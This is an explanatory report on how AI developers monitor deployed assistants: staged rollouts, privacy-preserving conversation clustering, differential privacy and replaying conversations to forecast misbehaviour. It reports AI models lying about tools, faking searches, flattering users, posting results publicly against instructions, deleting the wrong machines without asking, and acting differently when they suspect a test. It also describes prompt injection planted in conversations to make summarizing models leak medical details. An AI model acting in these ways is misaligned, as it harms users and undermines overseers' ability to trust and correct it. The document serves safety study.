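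In that example, the model had instructions to report its results only inside the company, but it posted them on a public website. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already read it, and several later entries in the same public programming contest credited it. A staged rollout limits how many people use a product, which for a chatbot is nearly the same as limiting how many people it can affect. An agent with access to the outside world can affect strangers even when its only users are a few employees, so its first stage also needs limits on what it can reach.

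### Slow and unmeasured harms

Staged rollouts work best for detecting failures that are frequent, appear quickly and are labelled. A developer with enough users can detect a rare failure by collecting more conversations. More conversations don't help if nobody measures the failure, but adding a label for it can help. OpenAI's A/B tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April, and after the rollback the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Its A/B tests could then measure the problem. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes a passage from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reporting that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones in early A/B tests of one GPT-5 model.

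The label covers only the sycophancy that its designers can recognise. *GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the improvement welcome but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery may produce a subtler kind that users don't notice. The measured rate of sycophancy would then fall more than the actual rate.

The choice of measure can also push a product in a harmful direction. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes a hypothetical company that constantly tests new models, instructions and features, and keeps only the changes that improve user retention. OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, a rapid-experimentation company, prompted the essay, but the essay offers no evidence that OpenAI works this way. In practice, *CharacterFlywheel* reports engagement as the primary measure of success in all its A/B tests, alongside other measures such as how often the model wrongly refuses a request.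 A model that encouraged unhealthy dependence could score well on engagement throughout a week-long test.

Dependence also develops slowly. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 daily ChatGPT users, part of OpenAI's research with a team at MIT. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more. The researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

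A randomized comparison could establish cause, but the control group would have to keep the old version for months, which is hard to combine with frequent releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, about one every ten weeks. After six months, a control group would be two or three updates behind, and if its members were doing better than everyone else, OpenAI wouldn't know which update was responsible.

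## What can usage analytics show without anyone reading conversations?

A staged rollout shows whether a new version does worse on the things its developer measures. Usage analytics, which measure in aggregate what people do with a product and how it responds, can also reveal things the developer didn't think to measure. The simplest analytics are counts. Microsoft counted how many Bing conversations had 50 or more messages, and OpenAI counted how many people let ChatGPT use their medical records without asking them each time. Counts don't show what conversations are about, so developers now have language models read and summarize them. This works well for learning what people use a feature for and for spotting misuse spread over many accounts. It is much weaker at showing whether the answers were good, and some of the steps that protect users' privacy also hide rare failures.

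### From conversations to clusters

Much of the later work builds on Clio, an internal Anthropic tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues made public in *Clio* (2024). The tool automatically groups similar conversations and shows analysts descriptions of the groups, a method called conversation clustering. Suppose an assistant has eight conversations in a day, each with a different user.

Clio starts with a random sample. It can sample conversations directly, which gives each the same chance of being picked, or sample the assistant's replies and look up the conversations they came from, which makes long conversations more likely to be picked. In this small example, it takes all eight conversations.

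A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, then extracts facts about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. It answers in at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Ordinary software computes other facts, such as the number of turns.

Another model turns each summary into a **vector**, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The table uses only two numbers for each summary, one for how much it is about money and one for how much it is about computers. The individual numbers in a real vector don't have such simple meanings.

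| | Conversation | Summary | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The designer wants to remind Marta at the Bluebird Café about €900 | Write a polite reminder about an overdue invoice | (9, 1) |
| 2 | A plumber is writing to a customer for the third time | Write a firm message about a late payment | (8, 2) |
| 3 | A tutor has not had any money from a pupil's parents since March | Ask for unpaid fees | (8, 1) |
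| 4 | A photographer's AI assistant emailed an invoice reminder to the wrong client | Write an apology about an invoice reminder | (7, 2) |
| 5 | A student's program never stops running | Fix an error in a short program | (1, 9) |
| 6 | A shop's checkout page fails on phones | Repair a web page | (2, 8) |
| 7 | An analyst's database search takes an hour | Speed up a database search | (1, 8) |
| 8 | A beekeeper in a small village has a sick hive | Identify a disease in bees | (1, 1) |

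Clio **clusters** the vectors with a standard method called k-means. The developer chooses the number of clusters, here three, and the method picks three starting centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats these two steps until no conversation changes cluster. If the starting centres are conversations 1, 5 and 8, the first four conversations join the first cluster, and its centre moves to their average, (8, 1.5). Conversations 5 to 7 form the second cluster, and the beekeeper is alone in the third. Nothing changes on the next round, so the method stops.

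Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few users. If the minimum is three, it removes the beekeeper's cluster, which protects the person who would have been easiest to identify.

A larger model **describes** each remaining cluster. It receives a sample of 50 summaries from the cluster, plus the 50 most similar summaries from outside it, and writes a short title and two sentences that set the cluster apart. The first cluster might be titled "Write messages about unpaid invoices" and the second "Fix errors in code". A model with separate instructions then rates each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5. If the café's name had appeared in the title, the rating would be low and Clio would remove the cluster.

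A real run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a **hierarchy**. A model proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to the one that fits best. For example, the invoice cluster and a cluster about freelance contracts might both go under "Help run a small business". Analysts can then browse from broad categories to narrow ones.

In the example, they would learn that four people asked about unpaid invoices and three about code, but not that an assistant had emailed the wrong client. The photographer's conversation is in the first cluster, but the summary of that conversation mentions only the apology, and the cluster's title leaves out the apology too.

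### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio could recover topics they already knew. They had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters by itself, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics, which the researchers gave it. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing, and more than 92% in every language.

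These were favourable conditions. Claude models summarized conversations that Claude had written, and each topic had nearly 1,000 of them on average, so the test shows little about rare topics. On a second set of conversations, covering 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between the topics. When Clio also had to create the broad categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered technical troubleshooting.

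The researchers also read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the summary left some topics out. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

An automated auditor checked material from 5,000 conversations for private information. It flagged about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was a model that had been right on 98% of a difficult test set. The result for descriptions is also limited evidence, because there are far fewer descriptions than conversations. If the 5,000 conversations had formed 100 clusters (an invented figure), finding no private descriptions would still be compatible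 with a true rate as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each, cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the first reading. At the same price per token, reading a 100,000-token agent session would cost about 2.5 cents, roughly 50 times as much as an average conversation. A developer might therefore have to settle for a smaller sample of these sessions, which are the hardest to test.

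### Misuse and mistaken safety filters

Clio's clearest successes involve patterns that nobody could see in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they formed a large cluster. Anthropic investigated, found that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, and removed them. Anthropic also found accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it detected several operations that a simple search for repeated text would have missed.

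In these cases, people did read conversations. Anthropic tells users that its employees get no access to raw conversations through Clio's research analyses. But in safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues explain, Anthropic does not apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check. Authorized staff can link results to individual accounts and review flagged conversations. The best evidence that Clio detects abuse therefore comes from a version with fewer privacy protections than the one Anthropic uses for research.

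Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its safety classifiers, the programs that flag or block harmful conversations. A model scored 500,000 conversations by how concerning they were, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements were more useful because they revealed the classifiers' errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

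Fixing this kind of problem does not require the original conversations. Anthropic staff quoted by Willison said they reduced needless refusals by taking topics from Clio, then hiring people to write new training examples on those topics and generating others with a model.

Developers can use clustering to see how people use a newly shipped feature. After Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, it ran its clustering tool, Clio, on a large sample of conversations that used the feature, because it expected its tests to have missed some risks. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped the company refine its safety measures and act against some accounts, but they do not name a specific failure that the analysis found. This example supports shipping and monitoring, but it is weaker evidence than the misuse cases.

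### What developers run now

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used it to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Google has its own system, Urania. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) point out in *CLIOPATRA* that several other providers have built similar platforms, but many have not published enough detail for outsiders to test them.

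The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. But over half of the conversations involved delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested a smaller share, so a developer that relied on it would have devoted too little of its testing to such tasks.

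METR is studying Claude Code sessions from before and after the release of a new model. Its early results suggest that newer models save users more time. The comparison depends on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI, although these estimates correlated with actual times from an earlier study of programmers. Time saved measures usefulness but does not show whether the agent stayed within its instructions.

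A developer can roughly measure autonomy without using a model to judge anything. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) mentions that software can count the human messages in each conversation. If people send fewer messages during equally long tasks, they are probably leaving more to the agent. The count can't show whether they do this because they have found the agent reliable or because they have stopped checking its work.

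The pilot also left out many of the products that are hardest to test. It excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and for Claude Code it covered only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Such a study would not include the accounting firm that wrote its own character for an assistant, so it could not show how the assistant behaves under the firm's instructions.

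### What the clusters leave out

Minimum cluster sizes can hide failures that happen thousands of times a day. If an assistant emails the wrong person in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a product with 100 million conversations a day will have 10,000 such failures daily, but a sample of 250,000 conversations will contain only about 25. With a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, an example that Annamalai and colleagues give, Clio would drop those cases even if they all landed in one cluster. A sample of 500,000 would be just about large enough to show the failure.

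Even in a larger sample, the cases would probably not form one cluster, because Clio usually groups conversations by what the user wanted. A misdirected invoice would go with other invoices, and a misdirected party invitation with other invitations.

The analyst can instead ask a question about the assistant's behaviour and count the answers. One sample question in Anthropic's appendix is whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. OpenAI could have used such a question when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Clusters of topics would have looked much the same before and after the update, since users still wanted the same things, but the share of conversations with any disagreement might have fallen sharply. However, the analyst has to think of the question first, and clustering was meant to find problems nobody had thought of. Software can do part of that work by searching replayed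 conversations for new misbehaviour.

Questions about behaviour are also less reliable than questions about topics. Anthropic warns that the 2024 accuracy figures cover only topics, so they are not evidence for the accuracy of clusters that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. If the model analysing the conversations must say what went wrong in each one and cannot answer "nothing", it will find something wrong every time. Clio's instructions also slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm, which helps safety staff but exaggerates ordinary problems. For example, Clio may label a reply that agrees with the user "uncritical sycophancy".

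Analysts who can't read the conversations are unlikely to notice such errors. In the pilot, the outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations from Claude's users, who ask for different things. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused misleading descriptions.

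Comparing clusters before and after a release is risky too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can grow or vanish even if users' behavior hasn't changed. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and clusters to understand what each category contains. The tool also assigns each conversation to only one cluster, though Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

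### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse. The bugs were in the systems that run Claude, and privacy controls slowed the search for them.

| Bug | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long inputs | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
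| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Fault in the software that selects each next word | From late August; Anthropic withdrew the change model by model, on 4 September and later | The most likely word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its usual tests and its practice of releasing changes to a small group first had both missed the decline. The tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints about Claude Code also seemed contradictory in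 2026.

Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company said these limits protect users but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

Clustering by topic would not have helped much, because people were asking for the same things as before. Clio also has the model summarize each conversation in English in at most two sentences, so a stray Thai word in the middle of an answer would almost certainly have been lost. A simple program that checks for unexpected characters would have caught it without showing anyone the text, and Anthropic has since added such a test.

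This case is only modest evidence against privacy controls. Anthropic calls its reliance on noisy evaluations the more fundamental problem, and it does not say how much sooner it would have found the bugs if engineers could have read everything. Its other remedies include running quality tests continuously on the live system and building better tools for investigating user feedback. Someone who presses the "thumbs down" button chooses to share a conversation, so engineers can study it without access to everyone else's. But this depends on users noticing the fault, and they will notice Thai characters in an English answer more readily than a slightly worse choice of words.

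### Attacks on the summaries

Clio's privacy depends on several models following their instructions, and an attacker can disrupt this with prompt injection against the monitoring system rather than the assistant. Annamalai and colleagues showed this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public conversations mixed with invented medical ones. Each medical conversation came from a target whose age, gender and one symptom the attacker knew. The attacker planted conversations similar to the target's so that Clio would cluster them together. The planted conversations contained hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries.

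With Claude models running the copy, the attacker named the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details. In a more cautious version of the attack, the attacker answered only when the disease appeared in the cluster's description. This produced answers for only 17% of the targets, but all of them were right. The researchers left Clio's final privacy check out of these tests. They examined it separately and found that it missed major leaks.

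The attack worked less often on larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the cautious version found the disease of only 2% of about 100 targets. Annamalai and colleagues still count this as a serious breach, because privacy protection should hold for every user, not just the average one.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study was collecting data, and enough of them would have to be randomly sampled. If a study sampled 1 in 1,000 conversations (an invented rate), the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample. The target's own conversation would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, however many the attacker planted. This makes the attack a poor way to learn about a particular person, though it might work for an attacker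 who didn't care who the victim was. Sampling protects people less when a new feature has few users, because the developer may want to analyse most of their conversations.

Before publishing the results of the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters. They identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This doesn't conflict with the result from Annamalai and colleagues, who planted conversations before the analysis, because the Imperial specialists worked only from the published descriptions. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which should make people harder to identify but will also hide more failures.

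### A mathematical guarantee and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can change what the developer publishes. This guarantee holds whether or not a model follows its instructions.

Suppose the developer publishes the number of conversations about unpaid invoices, which is 4 with the designer's conversation and 3 without it. Anyone who knew about the other three could tell from the exact count that hers was there. The developer therefore adds a random whole number *k*, positive or negative, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|*k*|), where ε (epsilon) is a number the developer chooses. If the published figure is 6, *k* was 2 if her conversation is in the data and 3 if it isn't. The first is more likely by a factor of

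e^(−2ε) / e^(−3ε) = e^ε

With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so a reader learns almost nothing about her from the figure. With ε = 1 it is about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

The general definition applies to any procedure *M* that turns a set of conversations into a published result. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets that differ by one conversation, and let *E* be any group of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *E*,

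Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Here δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of the main bound. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows.

At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a version of Clio with this guarantee. Urania adds noise when calculating the centre of each cluster and when counting its conversations, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the description receives only the most common keywords, never the conversations or their summaries. Instructions that an attacker hides in planted conversations can still influence which keywords a model chooses for them, but the noise limits what the result can reveal about other people's conversations.

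Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of conversations. They measured what share of the topics found by a simplified Clio, without the guarantee, also appeared in Urania's results. The total ε in the table is the sum of the ε values they allowed for each step, including choosing keywords.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
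| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting is loose by the formal definition, because one conversation could make some results up to e⁵ (about 148) times as likely. This is a worst-case limit, and the usual effect may be far smaller.

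Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared, but the less common ones are the most likely to disappear, and a developer looking for unexpected failures needs those most. They attribute much of the loss to their private clustering method, so a better one might keep more topics. *SHIP* (2026) is one of several attempts to improve on Urania and considers five methods with strict guarantees.

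Google has used Urania to study real use. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to prompts for making and editing images, and justifies this by noting that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones without the guarantee. The evaluator was a language model, which chose Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time. When it scored the two kinds separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is weak evidence of quality.

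Differential privacy loses much less information when the developer already knows what to count. With ε = 1, the noise changes a count by two or less about 93% of the time. If 25 conversations in a sample include a misdirected email, the published figure will almost certainly be close to 25, and the developer doesn't need a minimum count of 50 to protect the people involved. Mistakes by the model that identifies those conversations would affect the figure more than the noise. The heavy losses in Urania come from discovering topics, which a fixed list of questions can't do.

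Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, but people usually have many. If the designer uses the assistant to follow up on unpaid invoices every Friday, she contributes 52 conversations a year, and the limit on what the results can reveal about her weakens from e^ε to as much as e^(52ε). Protecting her whole year equally well could take 52 times as much noise, enough to obscure a count of 25. The developer could instead include only one conversation per user, but then it couldn't see how the assistant treats the same person over months, which is when memory has the most effect.

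## Can the full product be tested before release?

Developers can collect usage analytics only after people have the product. If they could test the unrestricted product under realistic use beforehand, they could keep its features and still know roughly what to expect. OpenAI has tried this with deployment simulation, which replays recorded conversations using an unreleased model to estimate how that model will behave after release. The method forecasts common failures fairly well when a new model replaces an old one in the same product. It helps much less with a new feature, because there are no recorded conversations in which people use it.

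### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose the freelance designer asked her assistant last month whether a client had opened her reminder. The assistant had no way of knowing and told her so. The developer wants to know whether its next model will also admit this or invent an answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps for testing this.

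1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, here the designer's question, and removes everything after it, including the old model's answer.
2. The new model writes its own answer to the same message.
3. An automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer has not recorded before.
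4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for a grading model, and has the grader count each kind. If 20 answers in 100,000 invent a fact, the forecast for real use is 20 in 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviour in real conversations, and the developer compares the two rates.

Random sampling makes the fourth step possible. OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts" taken from conversations where earlier models misbehaved, so models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. The failure rate from a random sample doesn't need a conversion factor like the one OpenAI applied to its stereotype test for ChatGPT agent.

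The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the researchers used the conversations. The sample excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all Enterprise and API customers, so it too provides little evidence about assistants that businesses have customized.

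### How close the forecasts came

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 Thinking and registered the forecasts publicly before looking at the real rates. They also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact. The median error across these releases was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

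The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Old model (GPT-5.2) in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
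| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools more than tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it also tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate. A product giving 100 million answers a day would have had about 35,000 cases daily instead of the expected 1,700.

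The simplest rival forecast is that nothing will change. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result. If a forecast gives the rate as *p*, and *K* of *N* real answers show the misbehaviour, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Its large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on the fourth row of the table, and calculator hacking then put it behind.

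The simulation was more accurate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's summary for general readers gives this comparison only for those 11. They matter most to a developer deciding on a release, but the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and a change that appears in the simulation may be an error.

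In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

OpenAI made only some of these forecasts before release. It registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, improved its software after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until a day later, so the second set could not have been fitted to them. But OpenAI could have used only the first set to decide on the release, and that set did not significantly beat either rival.

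To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not. Most of the largest errors came from this mismatch, and without it the largest would have been about 2.5. OpenAI suspected the mismatch arose because it ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since corrected. But when OpenAI repeated the check with GPT-5.5 for the GPT-5.6 system card, the median error was still 1.5.

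An audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found calculator hacking before the model's release. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. Clio might have missed it, because it usually groups conversations by what the user wanted, while this audit looks for faults in the answers. But the researchers ran the audit after the release, and finding one fairly common behaviour doesn't show how many others the audit would miss.

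### Simulating the tools

Replaying past tasks is harder with an agent than with a chatbot. If the designer's assistant repeats last month's task, it searches today's inbox rather than last month's, and if it can send email, it may send the client a second reminder. The developer may be unable to rebuild the inbox as it was, and giving an unreleased model live access could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

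OpenAI has tried testing agents before release by having a second model simulate their tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes what the tool would have returned. OpenAI took about 120,000 coding sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The simulating model had the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time (in which it could run commands), a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

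To measure realism, they showed another model the beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A model that couldn't tell the endings apart would choose the simulated one half the time.

A result near 50% can also mean that the judge is poor. The researchers tried to guard against this by alternately improving the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the simulated endings won 42% of comparisons for that model and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The sessions and the agents had changed too, so the drop may not be due to a better judge. The method also covers only sessions whose code OpenAI could recover. The designer's clients are people, so a simulator has no copy of them to consult.

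The best evidence that tool simulation can predict an agent's behaviour comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI replayed staff sessions, it found that the model took severely misaligned actions, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5 did. The company then monitored its staff's real use and saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI doesn't give figures showing how closely the forecast matched real use. The forecast also wasn't based entirely on use of the previous model, because some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

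### When a model recognizes a test

Tests can also mislead because a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would with real users. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an early case in which a model said in 1% or 2% of runs that it might be in a test. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend.

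Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that usually reveal a test. The researchers gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. The clues in conventional tests were exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

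The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, because a detector's verdict doesn't show how a model reasons while it works. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the runs in two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

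Newer models narrow this advantage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so part of the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% may reflect Astra's general tendency to mention tests. OpenAI therefore considers the 42.6% from the comparison of real and simulated endings more informative about evaluation awareness.

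This awareness matters because OpenAI used the same simulation to compare the two models' conduct. In 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is reassuring only if the models voice their suspicions, and OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

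Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which models with higher rates of metagaming heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may be careless, and a simulation would then overestimate the danger.

### Public conversations for outside testers

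Outside researchers usually have no recorded conversations to replay. One substitute is WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations anonymously.

OpenAI replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations with its newer models and compared the results with rates from real use, a comparison no outsider could have made. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used recent private conversations. WildChat also predicted which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Single forecasts could be much further off. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of them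 fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

The old conversations could still reveal a new fault. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use, although users wrote those messages more than a year before the model existed.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

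Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

WildChat is better suited to testing a model than a product. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, so they provide little evidence about long sessions. Outsiders who use a commercial model's API also test it without the company's memory feature.

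### What a replay can miss

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day. Misbehaviour that nobody has described yet can go unnoticed at higher rates. In the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers assumed their auditor would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which let them rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 1 in 35,000. A new kind just below that rate could occur about 2,900 times a day.

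A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting the estimate to account for this, but they leave it to future work. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for such cases.

The replay also tests only one new answer at a time, following earlier replies written by the old model. If a new model flatters its users, the simulation can catch the first flattering answer but not how a user responds after ten of them. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's estimates. It may still help detect problems that build up over a long session, as they did in Bing Chat, even if it doesn't improve estimates of average rates in ordinary chats.

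Some of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour depend on what the model was thinking. A false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that it knew better. If the reasoning becomes less readable, the rate can fall while the behaviour stays the same. OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in how well Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour, so part of the drop in flags from Sol to Astra could have this cause. Tomek Korbak, one of the method's main developers, told of being "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability", in words that Transformer quoted. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.)

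OpenAI also ran the simulations, supplied the grading models and checked the forecasts against data that only it holds. Outsiders can test the idea on WildChat, but they can't repeat the comparison with real use. Public registration partly makes up for this. It committed the researchers to their main hypothesis, that simulation would beat the old rates, and they reported that the hypothesis had failed. They also disclosed two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better.

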